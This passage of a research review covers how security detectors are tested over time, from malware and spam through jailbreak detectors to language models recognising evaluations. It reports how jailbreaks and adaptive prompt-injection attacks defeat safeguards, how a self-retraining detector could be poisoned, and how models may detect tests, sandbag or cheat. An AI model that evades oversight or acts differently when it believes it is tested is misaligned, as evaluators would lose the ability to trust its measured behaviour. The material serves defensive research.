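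Testers should count an item as missed if any of their attacks succeeds on it. Suppose one attack gets 50 of 100 files past a detector and another gets the other 50 past. Each attack has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who tries both gets every file through.

Designers must also report how the detector performs when nobody is attacking it and, if it sets some items aside, how many ordinary items it sets aside. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every check.

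### The altered file must still work

Altering a program may stop it from running, whereas a photograph with altered pixels is still a photograph. Many malware studies avoided this difficulty by changing the detector's numerical inputs instead of the file. The new numbers may not match any program that could be built, for example because they omit a function that the malware needs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets four requirements for a realistic attack.

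- The attacker uses only changes that a program can make automatically to a real file.
- The altered file still does what the original did.
- It looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- The changes survive routine processing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

No general method can prove that two programs behave alike, so researchers check the second requirement by testing both. Cavallaro (2023), in *Trustworthy AI… for Systems Security*, suggests checking whether the altered malware crashes, whether it still contacts the server that controls it, and whether it still encrypts the victim's files. These tests can miss damage to functions they don't cover.

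Pierazzi and colleagues identified weaknesses in three earlier attacks on malware detectors. A check for unused permissions could have undone the changes made by one attack, and simple tools could have spotted traces left by another. The third may have changed what the programs did, which might explain why so many of its altered apps failed. The success rates in those studies are therefore weak evidence of what working malware could achieve.

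Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tried both kinds of attack on a Windows detector designed to keep up with drift. An attacker who knew the model and changed only the numbers fed into it always succeeded. An attacker who saw only the model's scores and had to produce working files succeeded 13% of the time. Some of that gap comes from the difference in what the attackers knew. Training the detector on altered examples cut the two rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1% respectively, but training against one attack gave no protection against the other.

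The requirements also make it easier to compare attacks. If a new attack succeeds more often than an old one, it may choose its changes better, or it may have more changes to choose from. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier Android studies for introducing both improvements at once, and they gave every attacker in their own comparison the same set of permitted changes.

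### Keeping up with drift does not stop deliberate attacks

The REPLICANT study also tested whether the usual remedy for drift helps against attackers. The researchers followed seven Android detectors over three years, maintaining them in different ways. With active learning, the detectors received labels for 400 apps a month. Adversarial training added altered malware, labelled as malicious, to the training data. The table gives F1 averaged over time and the success of two attackers, one with full access to the original detector and one who saw only its verdicts.

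| Maintenance | F1 | Success with full access | Success with verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Both, combined in each update | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning gave the best F1 on ordinary apps but barely hindered the attackers, while adversarial training stopped them almost completely and did little about drift. McFadden and colleagues call robustness to drift and robustness to attack largely independent, but the remedies interfere with each other. Active learning on ordinary apps weakened the protection from adversarial training, raising attack success from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adversarial training also lowered average F1 in the first month from 0.80 to 0.75.

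The very low success rates in the table come from attackers who learned their methods at the start and kept using them while the detectors changed, so this part of the study tested the detectors on old attacks. Another experiment shows how much that can matter. The researchers trained the detectors against an attacker who had half of the code fragments, and that attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time. An attacker with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time.

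Analysts in this test did not see altered malware, and active learning might also have helped more if they had. Herzog and colleagues ran a version in which an attacker with full knowledge altered every malicious app, and the altered apps went into the pool from which analysts labelled 400 a month. Attack success fell from 100% to 26% for DRMD, the detector from McFadden's earlier study that can set apps aside. It fell to 55% for DeepDrebin but stayed at 100% for the linear model DREBIN. Retraining can therefore provide some resistance if altered malware reaches the analysts and the model can learn from it.

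### Success rate, cost and time

Most studies report the attacker's success at a fixed budget. Let *D*(*x*, *x*′) measure how far an altered item *x*′ is from the original *x*, let ε be the largest change allowed, and let *L* be 1 if the detector *f* gets the label *y* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The error rate under attack is

E_{(*x*, *y*)} [ max_{*x*′ : *D*(*x*, *x*′) < ε} *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ]

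This is informative only if ε is close to what real attackers can do. An alternative is to report the cost to the attacker, as the average smallest change that fools the detector:

E_{(*x*, *y*)} [ min_{*x*′ : *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*} *D*(*x*, *x*′) ]

No budget is needed here, but the measure assumes that bigger changes cost attackers more.

Attackers' success rate within a fixed budget of changes and the average smallest number of changes they need can rank detectors differently. Suppose half of all malicious files need 2 changes to get past detector A and the other half need 60, while every file needs 12 to get past detector B. With a budget of 10 changes, attackers succeed half the time against A and never against B. With a budget of 20, they succeed half the time against A and always against B. The average number of changes needed is 31 for A and 12 for B. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting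 the success rate against the budget, which would show all of this, and extending the plot until attackers always succeed.

The size of a change is a poor measure of a malware attacker's effort, because an attacker can add a lot of code without affecting what the program does. Time and attempts are better measures. Pierazzi and colleagues needed a few minutes, on average, to produce each altered app. McFadden and colleagues' simulated attacker, who saw only the detector's verdicts, got 78.8% of malware through within 20 submissions. These figures can still overstate the effort, because an attacker can reuse or sell a method that works, so the thousandth file may take almost no work. A tester would also need to know what the attacker earns to work out whether an attack is worth making, as in Dalvi's game, and these studies don't measure that.

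A company may care most about how long a defence will last. SpamAssassin's January 2007 release, for example, had already lost its lead on that year's spam. Time until failure depends on how hard attackers try, and a defence that few people use may last for years because attackers don't bother to evade it. The measured time also depends on when someone notices the failure, which can take months when labels are late.

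### Are worst-case tests too pessimistic?

Few criminals know how the detector they face works internally, so a company might dismiss tests that assume full knowledge. Evidence about real attackers gives this objection some support. Cavallaro's slides state that new detectors provoke an immediate response, but give no figures. The spam studies by Barracuda and by Guerra and colleagues suggest that some attackers adapt quickly and others hardly at all, but do not show how many are in each group.

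However, an attacker's lack of knowledge protects a detector less than the objection assumes. In Herzog and colleagues' test, an attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts still got 62% of detected malware past it. That attacker was simulated and could add a lot of code, but researchers have also defeated products in real use. Herzog and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues, who got past the phishing detector Chrome used at the time.

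The objection is stronger when a test lets the attacker adapt but not the defender. The detector with the best F1 let through 96.5% of altered malware when analysts never saw the altered apps, and 24.5% when those apps could be chosen for labelling. Herzog and colleagues compared this detector with MalSets, a version built so that adding code can never lower an app's malware score. The table shows the F1 of both.

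| | No attack | All malware altered | All malware altered, also to avoid analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary detector | 0.481 | 0.367 | 0.303 |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |

MalSets is the better choice only if most malware authors adapt to the detector. Even if all of them do, its advantage is small unless they also avoid the analysts. Its guarantee covers only added code. The threat model excludes attackers who remove or disguise code, so the study does not show how well MalSets would work against them.

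Worst-case tests are also useful when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion uses, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Someone trying to cause the failure may find it much sooner. If a capable attacker tries hard to cause a failure and can't, that failure is unlikely to happen by accident.

Carlini made the same argument to the alignment researchers, and added that their problem was harder than his. An image has a correct label, but nobody has written a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. He thought text might be easier to defend than images because there are far fewer possible inputs. But he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, and he doubted that anyone could do that for a language model. He advised the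 researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples.

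## Measuring jailbreak detectors over time

Jailbreak detectors check the prompts sent to a language model, its answers or both, and block whatever looks suspicious. Jailbreaks, like spam, are far outnumbered by ordinary messages, and people share successful ones on public forums. Researchers can therefore apply many of the tests used for spam and malware detectors. But labels are harder to get, because the attacker receives the answer and has no reason to report it.

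### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, ran a time-ordered test on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted prompts and voted on whether they worked. The researchers found 76 reusable prompts in archived copies of the site and treated each as new on the day its votes peaked. For each day, they drew ten prompts at random. About half the draws favoured prompts with the most votes, as a novice might, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. Pairing each drawn prompt with a different harmful request produced 3,000 jailbreaks.

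About 900 more came from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from forums such as Reddit and Discord. The researchers relabelled these prompts by hand and found that only about a third of the distinct prompts listed as jailbreaks met their definition. WildChat, a record of real conversations with a public chatbot, supplied the benign requests and also contained 54 jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They call this concept drift, although they assume that a prompt's correct label never changes. Under the narrower definitions in the first section, this is closer to covariate shift. The detector fails because people start sending prompts unlike those it learned from.

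The decline is much slower than DREBIN's in the TESSERACT tests. The way the researchers built the data may explain part of the difference. On average, each JailbreakChat prompt appears about 39 times with different requests, so a detector that has learned a prompt will receive it again many times.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The researchers then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts on the past week's prompts as labels. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign requests, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Weekly retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better. The threshold is uncertain because it depends on only about 20 wrongly flagged requests out of 19,650 benign ones.

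Retraining the detector on its own labels worked less well when it started with less data or went longer between updates. The table gives the share of jailbreaks the detector missed when it wrongly flagged 0.3% of benign requests.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
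| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, retraining the detector on its own labels barely helped. Retraining only on the half of the prompts it was least sure about was slightly worse than not retraining (it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks instead of 2.0%, at a false positive rate of 1%). In active learning, an analyst would have labelled these prompts, but here the detector learned from its own guesses on the prompts it was most likely to get wrong.

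Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it. The votes on JailbreakChat reflect what worked against the chatbots of 2023, whose developers were training them to refuse known jailbreaks. The drift is therefore partly adversarial, but attackers were reacting to the chatbots, not to this detector. An attacker who knew about the weekly retraining could look for prompts that the detector confidently labelled benign, which would then enter its training data with that label.

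The data also exclude jailbreaks that take several messages, those that work for only one request, and those generated by a program. These jailbreaks may drift faster than reusable prompts that people copy from a website.

### Checking what a prompt does

To find jailbreaks unlike any in the training data, Piet and colleagues added a method they call active monitoring, which tests a prompt's effect on a model.

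1. The monitor checks whether the model's answer was harmful and ignores the prompt if it was not.
2. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the harmful request.
3. The monitor combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and gives the results to a small model.
4. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the prompt a jailbreak.

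Counting the kinds of harm matters because a model sometimes ignores the new request and answers the original one again. Ten harmful answers of the same kind would show only that the original request succeeded.

This resembles AMTSO's advice to validate malware by running it. At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, fewer than the retrained detector did. But for two types of program-generated jailbreak that were absent from the training data, it caught 79% and 51% of those that produced harmful answers, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%.

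Active monitoring also caught three quarters of the harmful jailbreaks that the retrained detector had missed in the main data. That figure is weak evidence, since the retrained detector had 99.8% recall on 3,900 jailbreaks and so missed fewer than ten. The results on program-generated jailbreaks are a better reason to run both methods.

### Paying people to break a safeguard

Developers test their safeguards by hiring people to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researchers trained detectors for both prompts and answers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. They invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear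 weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a success.

About 183 people actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, based on usage logs (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and submitted 113 reports. No report showed answers to all ten questions. One seemed to, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let it keep sending text for a moment after the detector had flagged the answer. Testing the detector alone would have missed that fault.

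The system in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was too strict to sell. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which refused an extra 0.38% of traffic and needed 23.7% more computing. It blocked more than 95% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It did not go through the bounty programme, so the high resistance to human attackers was shown only for the stricter system.

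*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for each of four systems, along with the compute each one uses. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
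| Separate detectors for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One detector that reads the answer together with the prompt | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap detector that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| The same design, with a first stage that reads the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system, and none found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt is the lowest of the four, but the difference could be due to chance. If the last system were as weak as the first, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts would be 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. Attempts are also not independent, because a tester who finds an opening follows it up. The questions,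 the payments and the protected models also changed between systems. The fall in the computation required is much better established.

The refusal rates come from real traffic. For the last system, the researchers ran a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the new detector scored live requests without acting on them. They measured a refusal rate of 0.05% and compared it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Some of the refused requests may have been real attempts at misuse, so the refusal rate is an upper limit on how often the detector refused harmless requests, and it can't be used to calculate precision.

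A jailbreak can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions using two attacks that disguise requests and answers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with the first and 49% with the second. A safeguard that forces attackers to use the first attack therefore protects more than its success rate alone indicates.

### Hours until a jailbreak

Bounty results depend on who takes part. No bounty tester found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

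AISI often reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks safeguards, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. His team still broke every system it tested. The time varied with the subject, from about 5 hours for biological misuse to 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were only slightly harder to break, which suggests that the improvement came from work on safeguards. In 2026 the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

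The hours needed also depend on the attacker's skill and access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI had deep non-public access for its tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including versions of the models trained only to be helpful. A criminal would probably need longer, at least until someone shared a working method. AISI's team has also become more skilled with practice, so the safeguards could have improved even if the hours needed stayed the same from one year to the next. Attacking last year's system again with this year's methods would separate the two effects, as running an old antivirus product on new malware does. The developer would have to keep the old system available for this.

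### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They adapted their attacks to each defence, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for image classifiers. Prompt injections are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Attackers' success rates against most of the defences had originally been reported as near zero, and the adapted attacks raised most of these rates above 90%. Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing a defence on published prompts, which worked against some earlier model when they first appeared.

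The strongest attacks on image classifiers are automated, but people still do better than programs against language models. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. A convincing test therefore needs human attackers, which makes it expensive and hard to repeat.

Other papers report smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average success rate of the strongest attack on each defence rose from 21.7% with fixed prompts to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one model. On another model, it rose by 11.5 points. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a jailbreak detector that stopped nearly all fixed attacks missed about a third of adaptive ones. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses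 Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attack success rate against one defence for web-browsing agents rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. Against another defence, it rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%, because that defence was already failing.

These studies used different models, tasks and budgets, so their percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They do show that a low attack success rate on fixed prompts is poor evidence that a defence will resist new ones. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A company that suspends accounts after repeated blocked attempts might hold out longer than its detector would in such a test. The bounty programme told testers which of their answers had passed, which real attackers would have to judge for themselves.

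### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that security research on language models faces harder problems than research on simple classifiers. They use spam as an example of a well-defined problem, where an attack succeeds if the filter classifies a spam message as safe. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, but harm has no formal definition. It is also unclear which attacks should count, since a prompt that asks the model to repeat harmful text supplied by the user gets harmful output but reveals nothing new.

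Researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answers. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with this.

- Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is useless.
- An attack may fool the judge as well as the defence, so a successful jailbreak counts as a failure.
- A defence that uses the same judge to filter its answers will get a perfect score, whatever the judge misses.

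The third problem also affects malware tests that use antivirus verdicts as labels. The first problem can affect real results, as Anthropic's bounty programme shows. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading, either by making the questions nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to match many points on the marking scheme. Its results therefore probably overstate how much dangerous help the testers obtained.

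Rando and colleagues also consider the opposite view, that jailbreaks are easier to define because a model should never give certain information in any context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. The contrast with spam is less sharp than they suggest, since people also disagreed about what counted as spam. But each recipient could decide what was spam in their own mailbox. For jailbreaks, the developer has to define harm and then find a person or program to apply the definition.

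They recommend that researchers study narrow, formally defined problems to advance the science, but accept looser definitions when exposing a real danger. Narrow problems would make results comparable, but a defence that solved one might still fail against ordinary jailbreaks.

### Practices that carried over and practices still missing

Time-ordered testing and drift alarms needed almost no change to work for jailbreaks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes an alarm that measures how typical new prompts are of each known source of attacks, much as Transcend does for malware classes. The alarm signals when a stream of prompts has changed enough to need attention, while another detector screens each prompt. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags unfamiliar prompts and learns from them as ten types of jailbreak arrive in waves. That learning test included only jailbreaks the system had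 already flagged as unfamiliar, so the result doesn't show what happens to those it doesn't flag.

Replacing old test data has required more adaptation, because jailbreak researchers have no independent laboratory that collects new attacks for everyone. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a company's detector that was updated in six rounds based on failures found in live traffic. The researchers published test sets for six new threats found this way, because the usual benchmarks do not grow as new jailbreaks appear. Like the samples that antivirus vendors upload, the sets contain only threats that somebody noticed.

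None of these studies uses random release to estimate a detector's recall. Answering a blocked question about weapons to learn its label would be hard to defend. But as with quarantined malware, a company could run a random sample of blocked prompts on an isolated copy of the model and grade the answers without sending them to anyone. This would show how many blocked prompts would have produced harmful answers, but not what the senders intended.

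Missed jailbreaks are harder to count. The 54 jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues found in WildChat were about 0.27% of requests, probably an underestimate because they examined only prompts that had produced harmful answers. At that rate, a detector that misses 5.5% of jailbreaks lets through about one in every 6,600 requests, so a company would have to grade roughly 660,000 unflagged requests to find 100 misses. A language model could do the grading cheaply, but the best automatic grader that Piet and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 1.14% of harmless answers, which would add about 7,500 false reports to the 100 real ones. People would have to check all these reports, and users might object to having their conversations read.

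## Tests that the tested program can recognise

The attackers described so far change an item so that a detector misclassifies it. Some programs also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Malware analysts have dealt with such programs for decades, because much of their evidence comes from running suspect files in sandboxes. People who test language models now have a similar problem, since many models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

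### The sandbox as a measuring instrument

Malware authors often scramble a program's code to stop analysts from judging it by reading it. An analyst can instead run the program in a sandbox for a few minutes and record a trace, a list of what it did, such as the files it created, the settings it changed and the other programs it started. The analyst treats the trace as evidence of what the program would do on a victim's computer.

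Harmless behaviour in a sandbox is not reliable evidence that a file is benign if the file reacts to the sandbox. Evasive malware looks for signs of analysis and, when it finds them, stops or does only harmless things. An analyst who relies on the sandbox trace may label such a file benign, which distorts test scores in the same way as when every antivirus engine misses a piece of malware.

### How common evasion is

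Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) ran 100,000 malicious Windows programs, 20,000 for each year from 2016 to 2020, for *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*. Their tool could recognise 53 published evasion techniques and counter those that would have exposed it. The table gives the share of programs that used at least one of these techniques, counting only programs that started.

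| Files | Share using an evasion technique |
|---|---|
| Malware, 2016 | 32.0% |
| Malware, 2017 | 32.0% |
| Malware, 2018 | 29.8% |
| Malware, 2019 | 35.8% |
| Malware, 2020 | 40.4% |
| Legitimate programs | 8.4% |

The samples are large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the rise. But the figures count files that used a known technique, whether or not they hid anything. Maffia and colleagues left out four common techniques because ordinary programs use them for innocent reasons. When they ran files with and without a countermeasure to these four, 92% behaved the same way both times. Two of the techniques they kept were also doubtful as signs of evasion, since about 30% of the files that used them behaved the same with or without a countermeasure. On the other hand, the tool could not count unpublished techniques.

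Estimates of how much malware evades analysis vary widely because researchers counted different things. In 2008, Chen and colleagues found that 40% of 6,900 malicious programs did less harm under analysis. A year later, Bayer and colleagues reported that only 0.03% of 901,294 files used techniques aimed at the researchers' own sandbox, although 12% stopped without doing much. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) cites recent estimates of 40% to 80%. *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) examined 45,375 files from 2010 to 2019 and found that evasion increased by only 12%, but that the techniques changed greatly.

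Maffia and colleagues also found that malware had become less likely to check for a virtual machine, the simulated computer on which most sandboxes run. They suggest this is because companies now run many of their servers on virtual machines, so malware that refuses to run there loses victims. If so, sandboxes became harder to recognise because more of the computers that malware targets were also virtual machines.

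### What the sandbox does to detection scores

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared sandbox results with results on real computers, using about a million traces that an antivirus company recorded on its customers' machines in 2018. The malicious files in these traces had got past the company's other defences and infected someone's computer. The table shows how much malware the best detectors caught when they wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate files.

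| Traces used for training | Traces used for testing | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Customers' machines | about 17% |
| Customers' machines | Customers' machines | about 49% |

Evasion explains only part of the drop. The files on customers' machines were harder to judge because earlier defences had already stopped the easy ones. For one type of detector, matching the sandbox test's mix of malware families to that on customers' machines lowered detection from 93% to 63%. The remaining fall, to 17%, came from differences between the traces and from harder legitimate files, such as updates to Microsoft's antivirus program.

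The detectors had also learned peculiarities of the sandbox. One file name, probably linked to software installed on that sandbox, appeared in the traces of 9% of its training files, all malicious. On customers' machines, it appeared in the traces of 0.2% of files, none malicious. Detectors trained in the sandbox also learned to treat very short traces as a sign of malware, because evasive files stop early there. On customers' machines, short traces were no more likely to come from malware than longer ones. Evasion therefore raised the detectors' scores in the sandbox by giving them a clue that was absent in real use.

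Researchers usually give every trace the label of the file that produced it, so a malicious file that did nothing still adds a "malicious" trace to the data. Kaya and colleagues checked these labels for the WannaCry ransomware, whose traces are well documented. About 98% of its traces from customers' machines contained a known sign of the attack, so nearly all the labels were correct. The same check is hard for most malware families, because analysts have not studied them as closely.

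The 17% is the detection rate of the last detector alone, not of a whole antivirus product. If earlier defences stop 95% of malware and the last detector catches 17% of the rest, the product stops about 96%. The test set had only about 400 malicious files, and the researchers chose their model settings on the test data, which tends to make the scores too high.

### How analysts responded

One response was to run the same file in several environments and compare the traces. A difference shows that the file reacts to its surroundings, but not that it is hiding anything. Kaya and colleagues describe a harmless game launcher that downloaded files in one sandbox but only wrote a log in another, probably because it had no internet connection there. Neither sandbox recorded it starting a game.

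Similar traces from different sandboxes are weak evidence of how a program behaves on real computers, because sandboxes resemble one another more than they resemble real computers. A detector trained on one sandbox caught 95% of malware there, 61% in a second sandbox and 11% on customers' machines, so the drop in the second sandbox was less than half the drop on customers' machines. Training on both sandboxes hardly improved detection on customers' machines.

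Antivirus companies can also record traces of what programs do on their customers' computers. Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, in *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, studied 7.6 million traces from 5.4 million machines. The number of actions a program took varied six times as much between machines for malware as for legitimate software. Some of the variation was unrelated to hiding. For example, one worm behaved differently on a version of Windows where a particular method of attack worked. A single trace was therefore inconclusive, but the file names seen on three machines covered 90% of a program's executions on average. However, a company gets these traces only after the malware has run on customers' machines.

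A third practice is to treat a silent run as no evidence of whether a file is malicious. Maffia and colleagues counted a file as active only if it made at least 50 calls to the operating system. This keeps empty traces from being counted as harmless behaviour, but leaving those files out of the score can misstate the detector's recall on the full set. Suppose 300 of 1,000 malicious files do nothing in the sandbox, and a detector flags 665 of the other 700. Its recall on the active files is 95%. Its recall on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%, depending on how many of the silent files it would flag.

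### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Researchers look for evaluation awareness in what a model writes, in its answers to direct questions, and in its internal activity.

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers and count remarks about being tested. The result depends on which remarks count. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, include hedged ones such as "this might be a test". Such counts give a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found comments about tests less than 1% of the time in models that don't write out their reasoning.

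Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, used direct questions. They showed a model the record of a conversation and asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test or from real use. The conversation's score is the share of answers that say "test":

P(eval) = (1/K) × Σ v_k

Here K is the number of questions, and v_k is 1 if the answer to question *k* is "test" and 0 otherwise. The researchers scored 413 tests and 333 real conversations this way. They then calculated the ranking score, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5.

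The third method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate tests from real use in all six models studied, with ranking scores above 0.7 at the best layer. A successful probe shows that the model contains information about whether it is being tested, but not that the model uses that information.

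### Rates in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues collect several earlier counts of models' written remarks about being tested. Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports a rise from 20% to 80% during training. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental OpenAI training run. These percentages come from different tests and counting rules, so they can't be used to rank the models. Part of a rise during training may also come from a model starting to write down what it already recognised.

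With direct questions, Li and colleagues got the following ranking scores in September 2026.

| Models | Ranking scores, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open models | between 0.78 and 0.81 |

The newest model tested from each company scored highest, but Anthropic's lowest score came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so size may account for much of the difference. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also have successors that it did not test.

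Li and colleagues found two faults in earlier ways of measuring recognition. First, the questions that work best differ between models, and using one fixed set lowered some ranking scores by up to 0.08. Second, the real conversations came from a mixture of models, and every model rated Claude's as more like real use than GPT's or Gemini's. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A test of recognition can therefore partly measure reactions to another model's style, much as the malware detectors reacted to software installed on a sandbox.

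Another weakness of direct questions is that they suggest the possibility of a test to the model. If this raises every score equally, the ranking score does not change, but it may raise some more than others. Li and colleagues also assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. They regard their scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

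### What recognition would do to a test result

A model that recognises tests is itself a detector, with a recall and a false positive rate. A ranking score of 0.89 is compatible with a model that recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. Suppose that such a model would break a rule in 10% of cases, but only when it takes the conversation to be real. Testers would see the violation in 2% of tests, while users would get it in 8% of conversations. In general,

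rate in tests ÷ rate in use = (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

In this example, 500 tests would produce about ten violations, so they reveal the problem but understate it fourfold. This holds only if the tests vary enough that the model fails to recognise some of them. If all 500 contain the same giveaway, the model may recognise every one and never break the rule. An average ranking score can't distinguish these two cases, so testers need to know how recognisable each test is.

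A test can also overstate the danger if a model breaks a rule because it recognises that it is in a simulation with no real consequences. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments in which Abdelnabi and Salem, Hua and colleagues, and Anthropic each strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition. According to Li and colleagues, these interventions changed the models' safety-related behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the interventions may also affect other things the models do. The experiments do not show how often models act on their recognition without intervention, which Li and colleagues list as an open problem.

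### Advice from malware analysis

In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) compare evasive malware with AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. They define evasion as any behaviour that depends on recognising a test and makes the test unrepresentative, whatever the cause. They expect evasion to become plausible when an agent acts over several steps, can examine its surroundings, and benefits from appearing safe. An agent that can read files, check the time or use a network can examine its surroundings in more ways than a model that only answers questions.

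They recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. The malware evidence supports this, but only if the versions differ from one another as much as they differ from real use. Two similar sandboxes did not add much. Reporting the worst result also needs a correction for chance. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs in every environment, and testers run it 100 times in each of ten environments, the worst environment will show a rate of about 4% on average. Testers can avoid this by repeating the runs in the worst environment and reporting the new result.

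Their second recommendation is shadow execution, in which the agent works with realistic tools but the testers block any action that can't be undone. Comparing its behaviour there and in ordinary tests would show whether realism matters. The comparison fails if the agent notices that its actions have no effect.

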